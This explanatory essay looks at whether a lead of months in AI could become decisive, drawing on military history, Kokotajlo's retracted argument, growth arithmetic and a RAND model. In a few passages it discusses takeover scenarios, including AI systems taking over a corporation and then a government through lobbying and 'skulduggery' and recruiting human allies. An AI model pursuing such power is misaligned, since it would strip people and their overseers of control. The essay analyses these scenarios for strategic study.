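# Technological lead and strategic surprise: could a rival's AI move too fast to understand or catch up with?

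## Leads, surprise and the time a rival has to respond

A technological lead is an advantage over rivals in a useful technology, such as better radar, more accurate missiles or more capable computer programs. Governments have long feared that a rival would gain such a lead unnoticed and use it before they could respond. Cameron Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026) quotes the American diplomat Henry Kissinger, who said that every country lives with the nightmare that an opponent's breakthrough will endanger its survival.

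The fear about artificial intelligence (AI) is that one company or government will get a few months ahead, its AI systems will take over the research that improves AI, and progress will become so fast that rivals can't work out what the leader has, let alone match it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and much of the dispute about AI competition is over whether a lead of months could grow into one. There is no precedent for such an AI, but there are many past cases of states that were ahead, believed they were, or believed a rival was. Interpreting those cases requires a few distinctions that people often blur when they talk about races.

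### Being ahead and being unexpected

A state surprises its rival when it does something the rival did not know it could do, or knew about but did not understand. Efraim Kam, whose work the Israeli officer Meir Finkel summarises in *On Flexibility*, distinguishes these two cases. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Americans did not know about the Japanese torpedo. In 1967, the Egyptians knew Israel had an air force but misjudged what it could do to theirs in the opening hours of a war.

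Leads without surprise are common. During the Cold War, US Air Force planners put their lead over the Soviet Union at three to five years in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Preview of the Technology Revolution*, where the Soviets could read the estimate too.

A country can also surprise its rivals without a technological lead. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) recall in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised the world, even though India was the sixth country to demonstrate nuclear weapons publicly, more than fifty years after the first. In a simpler example, the designers of the Pearl Harbor torpedo got their effect from a few improvised wooden fins, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine.

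A surprise of this kind is strategic if it is large enough to upset a state's whole plan for its security. Most upset only a battle or a budget. Under Langan Riekhof and Lin's stricter test for strategic technological surprise, a development must unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain, and require a major response. They concede that the last condition makes the label "somewhat discretionary", since policymakers' reactions help determine how large a surprise is.

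They also insist that the surprised party has to be a decision maker. This matters because a rival is made up of several groups of people, and those who know about a development are often not the ones who decide how to respond. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress in papers and patents.

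### Handel on technological surprise

In *Technological Surprise in War* (1987), Michael Handel, a professor at the US Naval War College, used historical cases to identify types of technological surprise, the conditions that produce it and possible remedies. His best example is chaff, the strips of metal that aircraft drop to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. The Germans understood chaff early in the Second World War and had tested a version of it, but they stopped the programme for fear that the British would hear of it and develop a countermeasure. The British went ahead with chaff anyway, and Handel argues that Germany lost the defensive air battle over its own territory because it had chosen to ignore chaff.

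Neither the British nor the Germans had a lead in the relevant knowledge, and the British advantage came from a decision. Handel draws the general lesson that more than one side will develop any important weapon that can be developed, "given the universal logic of science", and that it is prudent to assume the enemy knows as much as oneself. If he is right, a secret discovery is a weak basis for a lasting lead.

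Handel's second case is the German 88 mm gun, an anti-aircraft weapon that the Germans turned on British tanks in North Africa in 1941. *Desired organizational characteristics* (2021), an unsigned summary of the literature, cites Handel as saying that British commanders gathered so little intelligence on these engagements that they did not know about the weapon until several months after its first use. It also reports from Handel that the British already had excellent anti-aircraft guns of their own, but a rigid regimental culture kept them from firing these at German tanks.

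Finkel reports that Handel, writing about deception, distinguished between concealing a state's strength, as the Soviet Union did before 1941 and Israel did before 1967, and inflating it, as Hitler and Mussolini did in the 1930s. Deliberate deception can therefore make an outsider's estimate of who is ahead badly wrong in either direction.

James Wirtz, who has assembled a general theory of surprise from Handel's scattered remarks, argues in Military Strategy Magazine that complete surprise leaves the opponent unable to respond for a while. The attacker can then do things that would be impossible against an alert enemy. As the surprise fades, the ordinary balance of strength matters again, which usually hurts the attacker because it is mostly the weak who gamble on surprise. Wirtz also takes from Handel the "risk paradox" that more audacious plans are safer because their victims are less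 likely to believe the warnings.

All this concerns surprise attack (Wirtz's example is the Hamas raid of October 7, 2023) and only partly applies to technology. In the AI scenario, the side that achieves surprise is also the stronger one. It is still stronger after the surprise wears off, so its rival can take little comfort in surprise being temporary.

### Four types of technology surprise

The committee behind the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, uses a typology that began in the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service:

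1. A major breakthrough in science or engineering, which the committee considers rare. Its example is stealth: a secret American programme of the 1970s led to the F-117, an aircraft that could evade Soviet-type radar. (Even here the Americans built on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev.)
2. The revelation of progress that somebody has made in secret. British codebreakers read German messages in the Enigma cipher with the help of a machine, the Bombe, and their government kept the machine secret until the mid-1970s.
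3. Temporal surprise, when a rival gets somewhere sooner than expected. The committee's example is British radar in the Battle of Britain, though what it describes is better radar more than faster progress. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* (2009), an earlier symposium report with the same four types, has a cleaner example in North Korea's nuclear programme.
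4. A new use of things that already exist. The German army that invaded France in 1940 had none of its famous heavy tanks yet. It won by concentrating the tanks it had in Panzer divisions, with infantry and aircraft in support.

The first two types usually involve a lead. The third doesn't have to, because a state that is catching up can surprise the leader by doing so quickly. The fourth requires no technical advantage. The fear about AI is mainly of the third type, with some of the second. The worry is that an organisation could make progress faster than outsiders think possible and not publish it.

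### Two ways to measure a lead

A clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The Air Force's three to five years was a clock-time lead. A capability lead is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment.

How much capability a lead in time gives depends on how fast the field is improving. Suppose two countries build missiles, and one is two years behind the other on the same path. If engineers in both countries halve the average miss distance every ten years, the leader's missiles land about 13 percent closer to their targets, which might not matter militarily. If they halve it every year, the same two-year lead makes the leader's miss distance a quarter of the follower's.

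A clock-time lead of two years means the follower is now where the leader was two years ago. It also implies a forecast that the follower will need two years to reach the leader's current position. That forecast holds only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did, and there are reasons it might go faster or slower.

Diffusion speeds it up. This is the spread of a technology to others by publication, trade, copying, hiring or theft, and participants in the 2009 symposium thought that transfers of technology often lay behind progress that came sooner than expected. Absorption slows everyone down. This is the work of turning a technology into working forces, procedures and industries, and a state that has bought or stolen a device still has all of it to do. (And when the follower does arrive, the leader will normally have moved on.)

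### The leader's chain and the rival's

To benefit from a lead, the leader has to discover something, build it, field it in useful numbers, and use it for a gain that matters. Failure at any step wastes the lead. Late in the Second World War, Germany introduced jet aircraft, the V-1 cruise missile and the V-2 ballistic missile. It had too few jets to trouble the Allied air fleets, and the missiles' warheads were too weak to change the politics of the war, as the article on the wooden fins also recounts.

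The last link is the least automatic. Handel's article opens with a complaint that inventors don't know what soldiers want and soldiers don't know what science could give them. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* discusses Stephen Rosen's idea that peacetime innovators need a "new theory of victory" before they need reorganisation and money. Such a theory describes what the next war will look like and how to win it. The Germans had one for their tanks in 1940.

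Meanwhile, the rival has to detect the new capability, understand it, decide what to do, and field an answer. The time this takes is the rival's response time.

Detection can fail for months, as it did with the 88 mm gun, or for a whole war, as it did with the Bombe. Participants in the 2009 symposium thought that whether a target has a viable response depends on how long it takes to discover that an adversary is using a technology, and they saw this lag growing, particularly in cyber operations. A target may also detect a technology without understanding its effects. Tracy notes that British leaders early in the First World War knew about machine guns but failed to appreciate how much they helped entrenched defenders.

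Deciding may be where most of the time goes. The Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed half a century of events that had caught the United States unprepared, and found that in nearly every case someone, somewhere, had foreseen the event. The forecast had sat among hundreds of others that looked equally plausible, or it had been easier to ignore the risk than to act on it. Officials had believed that the adversary was not up to it, or wouldn't dare, or was years away. The Board's older example is Albert Einstein's letter of 1939, which told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and that Germany might build one. Roosevelt's first response was a study on $6,000 a year, and the Board counts two years lost. (Germany, as it turned out, was never close to a bomb. A rival can run its whole chain against a lead that does not exist.)

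The response itself also takes time. When Afghan guerrillas began firing Stinger anti-aircraft missiles at Soviet helicopters in 1986, Soviet forces took about 18 months to adapt, according to the same unsigned summary that covers the 88 mm gun.

A rival can respond by copying, but also with a countermeasure, a change of tactics, a threat of retaliation or simply its size. The Board's entry for the American response to Pearl Harbor, for example, is that the country "used depth and capacity". Response time is therefore different from clock-time lead. A state five years behind in some weapon may need only a few months to blunt the weapon's effect, while a rival that could build the weapon quickly may take years to grasp why it should.

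A lead is decisive only if the leader can exploit a discovery before the rival detects the new capability, understands it, decides what to do and responds. For a lead of a given size, much therefore depends on when the rival detects the capability. Suppose the leader needs three years from discovery to exploitation, and the rival needs two years from detection to response. If the rival detects the capability after six months, its response is ready half a year before the leader can exploit the discovery. If it detects the capability after two and a half years, its response comes a year and a half too late.

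People who fear a runaway lead in AI think the leader's chain of steps could shrink to months while the rival's, which passes through ministries and procurement offices, stays as long as ever. One reply is that the leader also has to go through similar offices to field and exploit its technology. The dispute depends partly on how much of the leader's chain AI could speed up.

### Four questions for any case

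Whether a given lead was decisive, or could have been, comes down to four questions.

1. How long was the lead? The answer should be in clock time, with a separate account of what the leader could do that the follower could not.
2. What did the rival know? It may have been ignorant of the capability, or aware of it and wrong about its effect. It also matters whether the knowledge had reached anyone with the power to act.
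3. How did people at the time judge the lead? Their estimates err in both directions. Tracy studied four Russian weapons that made their debut in the war in Ukraine, three missiles and a glide bomb, and found a mismatch between expectation and performance for every one, some of them overrated and some underrated. Four systems from one war are a small sample, but he finds the same pattern in the poison gas of the First World War, which people had imagined as a weapon without defence and which soldiers came to regard as one more hazard. Nuclear weapons are his exception.
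4. Could the rival respond? It could do so by matching the leader or by some other route, but it had to be in time, before the leader had turned the advantage into something that a later answer could not undo.

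## The argument that a lead of months in AI could be decisive

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The writer Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes the key passage, in which Good calls this process an "intelligence explosion" and adds the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was thinking about people and machines, not rivals, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

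Nick Bostrom considered competition between AI projects in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014) summarises his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading guide to the book. A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between its capability and everyone else's is big enough. The faster AI improves during its "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, the bigger that gap will be. Bostrom noted that leading projects in past technology races had been a few months to a few years ahead. If takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. He said the gap also depends on other things, such as how easily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the leader or confiscate its winnings.

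Bostrom's version works best if AI improves very abruptly, and many people who doubted the abruptness also doubted the conclusion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued for the conclusion without assuming abrupt improvement. He granted a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, with continuous progress spread over many projects. Several times in the past 300 years, Kokotajlo thought, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If everything happens ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage that thirty years gave then, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that some AI project would gain such an advantage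 at 30 percent or more.

In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and leaks, spying and sales cut the front-runner's one-year lead to six months. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster, six months equals 5 to 50 years at the old speed (his post gives 15 to 150). Even on his assumptions, a six-month lead reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least sixty times faster.

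In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the argument to make a case for national policy. He writes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

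These authors differ over details, but the argument they share has four steps:

1. AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates.
2. A clock-time lead of a fixed length therefore becomes a larger and larger lead in capability.
3. The leader keeps its clock-time lead while this is going on.
4. The leader turns its capability into power over its rivals before they can respond.

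### The arithmetic of a fixed lag

Suppose capability doubles at a steady rate and the follower is on the same path as the leader, some months behind. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then 2^(lag / doubling time). If capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lag makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lag makes the leader 64 times as capable.

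| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.3 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 23 | about 260,000 |

The middle columns are close to some estimates of one component of AI progress. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite one estimate that it triples every year and another that it grows tenfold. That means a doubling about every 7.6 months or every 3.6 months. (Efficiency isn't capability, and nobody has an agreed unit for capability anyway, so "64 times as capable" doesn't mean 64 times as dangerous.)

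Under steady doubling, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same for a given lag. If the doubling time is four months and the follower is six months behind, the ratio is 2.8 now and will still be 2.8 in ten years. A fixed lag becomes a larger proportional gap only if the doubling time gets shorter, so fast progress alone doesn't justify the fear of a runaway lead.

In one simple formula for acceleration, capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is a date at which the formula gives infinity. Under this formula, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows even if the follower stays exactly half a year behind. When the leader is a year from T, the follower is a year and a half away and the ratio is 1.5. When the leader is 0.1 year from T, the follower is 0.6 year away and the ratio is 6. The ratio passes 50 when the leader is less than four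 days from T.

Shortages of chips, electricity or data would slow growth before T, so the curve would never reach infinity. But the argument requires only that growth stay fast long enough for the gap to become large, and the formula doesn't predict when growth will slow.

The same arithmetic applies to response time. Suppose a government today takes 18 months to respond to a new AI capability, about as long as Soviet forces took to adapt to the Stinger missile. In that time the leader's capability grows about 6-fold if it doubles every seven months and 23-fold if it doubles every four, so the government's response addresses a model the leader has long since replaced. A defence tuned to what last year's model could do will be out of date, but disconnecting a weapons system from the internet may work about as well against the new model as against the old one.

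### The mistake Kokotajlo found

All these calculations hold the lag fixed. Kokotajlo's 2019 post had instead argued that a leader who hoarded its discoveries would tend to lengthen its lead. He withdrew the argument in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), where he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in clock time. He added that commenters had criticized that part of the post at length, but as far as he could tell none of them had caught the mistake.

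In his toy model, projects discover ideas and either publish them for everyone to use or hoard them. A project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose the leader has 100 hoarded ideas and the follower has 10. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, the leader's 90 extra ideas give it a lead of three years. If general progress speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 300 ideas a year, the leader is still 90 ideas ahead, but its lead in clock time shrinks to 0.3 years.

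One defence of the argument is that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress accelerates, which Kokotajlo had said and still believes. If dominance used to take a thirty-year lead at 30 ideas a year and now takes a three-year lead at 300 a year, it requires 900 private ideas in both cases. A leader with 90 of them has a tenth of what it needs, the same share as before the acceleration. Acceleration alone therefore doesn't bring the leader closer to dominance, which depends on how much of the new progress only the leader has.

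Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This represents the case where every project keeps its discoveries secret and relies only on its own, which is also the case the table describes. If 90 percent of the lead car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing equally on both cars, the distance between them grows only slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for public research, which speeds up every project.

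The figures in the table depend heavily on the source of the acceleration. The same starting lead and the same speed-up can produce either an overwhelming advantage or almost none. A leader six months ahead at a 12-month doubling time is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the whole field speeds up to a one-month doubling time and each developer's acceleration comes only from its own work, the lag stays at six months and the ratio climbs to 64. If all the acceleration comes from outside and reaches every developer at once, the ratio stays at 1.4 and the lag drops to about two weeks.

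A commenter on the retraction thought the flaw affected the timing but not the core claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a dominant project, but thought the flaw had overturned his main argument for expecting one. He seems right, since the automatic shrinkage works more strongly against any one project when research is spread more widely. He now guessed that a corporation would probably become dominant if it was doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He did not derive the number, so it is best read as a suggestion to measure how much of the research happens inside one corporation.

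### What doesn't speed up

The best reply to the retraction is that some things don't speed up when research does. Spies still need time to get hired, and employees still need time to become disgruntled. A commenter on the retraction suggested that if leaking and spying speed up less than research does, hoarding gets easier. Kokotajlo, who had made much the same claim in 2019, agreed that this would be a factor but no longer knew whether it was big enough to outweigh the shrinkage.

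The toy model can show what is at stake. Let the leader discover ten private ideas a year on top of the 30 that everyone gets, and suppose no one else hoards anything. To get from 90 private ideas to the 900 it needs, the leader has to keep its secrets for 81 years. If all research goes ten times faster, it has to keep them for about eight years, and at a hundred times faster for about ten months. The leader's share of progress is the same in every case. Keeping an industrial secret for 81 years is hopeless, as England found when it tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country and spies and entrepreneurs carried it out anyway. Ten months is a different matter. (The calculation leaves out independent rediscovery, which would speed up along with everything else. Handel's rule that more than one side will develop any important weapon applies to ideas as well.)

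AI companies may not be able to keep secrets for even ten months. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but he also thinks the leader is quite likely to lose it. In his view, security at American laboratories is so poor that China could trivially steal the key algorithms, or steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion.

The effect of a theft also depends on what is stolen. According to a participant in Grace's reading group, Bostrom argued that a follower with access to the leader's work would still need months to change its approach. The participant didn't see why, since anyone who has the code can run it. Both could be right, because someone who steals a trained model can use it as soon as they have the chips to run it, while someone who steals a research idea has to understand it, implement it and train a new model. If a takeoff lasts only months,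 that delay could decide whether the theft lets the follower catch up.

### States and companies

In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano gave his own reasons for doubting that a small group could get so far ahead. He argued that a technology is more useful the more widely its owner can deploy it, so a small group usually sells or leases what it has. If it refuses, it continues to do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technological advantage is so large that its size doesn't matter. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, a jump he considered conceivable but unlikely.

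The multiple depends on where the group starts. For an organisation that spends a hundred billion dollars a year, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase, which is still enormous. Selling is also less of a sacrifice than Christiano's argument suggests, because a company can rent out a model over the internet, as AI companies do, and earn revenue without revealing how it built the model.

Christiano doesn't extend his doubts to states. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, he agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerates. States differ from companies in ways that matter for the toy model. A state can tax the whole economy, including the part that public AI research has made richer, and spend the money on a secret programme that never has to sell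 anything. It also has an army and can confiscate what a company has built.

Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a corporation that takes over the American government through technologically enhanced lobbying, activism and some skulduggery rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the corporation. In Grace's reading group he had defended the conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents. Others there objected that Cortés and Pizarro had won with the help of local rebels and European diseases. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find allies among the humans too. The answer has some force, but if a few hundred Spaniards needed many thousands of allies, their success is as much evidence of the divisions among their victims as of the length of their technological lead.

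### From a lead to power

The rest of the evidence that a thirty-year lead was once enough comes mostly from naval and air warfare and from colonialism. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, writes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, that newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete, and that this pattern continued through the *Dreadnought*. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one ship of the new type could defeat all the old ships combined.

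The Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906 and commissioned it that December. It carried ten 12-inch guns where most battleships had four heavy guns, and it was faster than any of them. Judged by its heavy guns, it was a match for two or three older battleships, but far from a match for a whole fleet. Germany started building its first equivalents, the four ships of the Nassau class, in 1907 and commissioned the first in October 1909.

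Britain's clock-time lead was therefore a little under three years. The Germans knew about the ship almost at once, since King Edward VII had launched it in public, and they could build their own. Britain gained nothing in the meantime that the Nassaus couldn't undo. The lead may even have hurt Britain, since the new design reduced the value of all older battleships, in which Britain had a large advantage.

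The case suggests that great powers watching one another closely ended up with leads of about three years, a tenth of what Kokotajlo thinks they needed. He also says that a few leading nations kept each other in check throughout the industrial era. The case doesn't refute his claim about thirty years, since a squadron of 1906 would presumably have destroyed a much larger squadron of 1876. But even thirty years may not be enough for every purpose. The United States was at least that far ahead of the Taliban in military technology when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, and the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

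Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison has a different weakness. The coalition had already built its better weapons in large numbers and trained crews to use them. An AI laboratory that is a year ahead has a better model, but its government still has to put the model's inventions into use. Aschenbrenner answers that automated labour and robot factories would speed up this work too, though he grants that many frictions could slow things down.

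A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of six months would equal about five years of twentieth-century military progress. That is far smaller than the gap between the coalition and Iraq, so the claim that months could be decisive must rest on something else. Aschenbrenner bases it on what the first superintelligent systems could do by themselves before anyone had deployed them widely. He suggests hacking that shuts down older militaries, small drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, and new biological weapons. He introduces these with "perhaps" and gives little further argument for them. He also thinks a lead of a couple of years would defeat even a nuclear deterrent.

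Claims about different routes to dominance need separate evidence. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes assessing how plausibly an actor could use each route. That seems right, because the required lead differs so much between routes. A lead of weeks could be enough for a cyberattack if the target's defences were bad enough, while a route that depends on new factories would take at least as long as building them.

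Aschenbrenner also wants the leader to be able to use some of its lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Pausing would shorten the lead, which makes it less likely to be decisive. A leader two years ahead could pause for that long, but one only two months ahead couldn't, and he expects it would race ahead regardless.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

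There is now some data for only the first step of the argument, that progress accelerates because AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when AI progress would show what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time, as in the formula with T.

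The loop at the centre of their model runs as follows. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Good thought an explosion would then follow "unquestionably". It doesn't have to, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Growth accelerates only if the feedback is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty. The economists express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one percent, and arrive at this condition:

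return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the link from algorithms to capability at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The remaining factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

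The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress probably isn't yet accelerating under its own power.

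This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. With the tenfold yearly estimate for algorithmic efficiency instead of the threefold one, and all else unchanged, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. But if research inputs are growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness was rising, so the latest models may be above it.

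Two of the nine work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In METR (2026), a note on the paper, they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they conclude that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Other evidence is just as mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from writing code by hand, to using chatbots for snippets, to using agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from it, both of them the company's reports on its own product. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64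 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because research isn't held back by a shortage of code. The comparison of decisions is more interesting, because people who expect a human bottleneck usually expect it to be in judgement or "taste".

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports a more direct test by METR. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that by then each further one percent took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models the already optimised code and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements. METR published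 the work in July 2026, and results of this kind go out of date quickly.

If the acceleration does come, it may come only in some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely at first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. A rival would then be less likely to face an early lead in robotics or weapons manufacturing. But hacking is close to programming, so the route to power that needs the shortest lead may also be the first to open.

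Computing power could be another limit. So far algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large models, and the paper's appendix considers an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless beyond a certain point until the developer has more chips. A leader's automated researchers would then soon run out of useful discoveries to make. The leader's private share of progress would depend largely on its share of the world's chips, which spies can't copy. This would make it harder for a follower to catch up by theft, but also less likely that it would be left behind overnight.

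The model does not include rivals. The economists warn that firms with "relatively small gaps in technical skill" could develop large gaps in capability and power, but they list this as a possible consequence of an acceleration and don't derive it from the model. So Kokotajlo's question about the wind is still open, even if the acceleration happens exactly as they describe.

A rival would also find it hard to tell from outside whether the acceleration had started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of systems, and below 1 the effect dies away. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be very fast while the number is still below 1. A government could therefore react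 too late if it waits for a visible jump in new models, or overreact if it treats rapid progress as proof that the threshold has been passed. Better evidence would come from inside the companies, such as the share of their research budget that they spend on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public data on that share and found almost none.

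## A RAND simulation of when an early lead lasts

Kokotajlo's retraction left open whether a leader's advantage grows or shrinks once everyone speeds up. Sytsma (2026) examined a version of that question in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, an American public policy research organisation. The study ran a model of two competing economies 4,000 times.

The model centers on the difference between self-limiting and self-reinforcing leads. A self-limiting lead shrinks because rivals copy the leader and catch up faster than it can pull away, while a self-reinforcing lead grows because being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. Sytsma calls the second case a "decisive economic advantage", in which feedback between AI capability, its use and investment widens an early lead until the follower can no longer catch up soon enough to matter.

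The size of a lead at a given moment doesn't determine whether it is self-limiting or decisive. A country that is ten times as productive as its rival but whose lead is shrinking has a self-limiting lead, while one that is 10 percent ahead and whose lead is compounding may have a decisive economic advantage. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this term does not imply world domination. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer side could coerce the poorer one.

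### Four gaps

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs of countries. It tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI systems are, and the deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour their economies use. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI. The capital gap covers everything else that makes workers productive, such as factories and machines. Together, these four gaps determine the income gap, which is the difference in income per person.

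The gaps widen because firms use AI more widely as it improves, and wider use produces data and experience that improve it further. Better AI and wider use both raise the leader's income, and the leader spends some of the extra income on hardware to run more AI. The gaps narrow as the follower copies technology and builds its own data centres, and as the leader's firms eventually run out of easy places to use AI.

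After the head start has faded, the main equations are:

- change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − a penalty if hardware is short
- change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

All changes are per year. β measures how much deployment improves technology, ρ how much better technology increases deployment, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, so leads in deployment and hardware fade unless the other gaps sustain them. When hardware is short, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation.

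The crucial coefficient, λx, can be positive or negative. If it is −0.14, diffusion halves the technology gap in about five years. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy the improvements, and Sytsma classes the run as an intelligence explosion. This includes runs with a λx of only 0.01, at which the gap would take about 70 years to double by itself. Cunningham and colleagues use the term much more strictly.

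The gaps are differences between logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between leader and rival is squared. At the highest value Sytsma allows, 0.5, the technology gap doubles about every 1.4 years. A leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good as its rival's would then be about 26 times as good after a little over four years, even without help from deployment.

### When deployment and learning overpower diffusion

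A lead can reinforce itself even if λx is negative. Suppose hardware is plentiful and hold the deployment gap at 1. It pushes the technology gap up at a rate of β, while diffusion pulls it down in proportion to its size, and the two forces balance when the technology gap reaches β/|λx|. That technology gap in turn pushes deployment up at a rate of ρβ/|λx|, against a downward pull of |λz|. If the push is stronger, the deployment gap grows, and the cycle repeats on a larger scale. The condition for a self-reinforcing lead is therefore:

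βρ > λxλz (when λx and λz are both negative)

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. In one of his illustrative cases, diffusion is fast, with both λs at −0.2, but the feedbacks β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of the feedbacks, 0.81, is greater than the product of the λs, 0.04, so the lead grows. In another case, which he calls the scaling wall, both λs are −0.25 and the feedbacks are only 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the feedbacks, 0.005, is then less than the product of the λs, 0.0625, so the lead fades.

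The flywheel needs hardware, but a leader that deploys AI quickly tends to run short of it. The leader then has to earn the money for more chips before it can learn from running more AI. With fast capital, this slower loop widens the lead if βμ > λx(λh + μ), again assuming λx is negative. The sum in brackets is also negative for nearly all the values Sytsma uses. He calls the result a hardware moat, because a shortage that slows the leader can also keep out a follower with less to invest.

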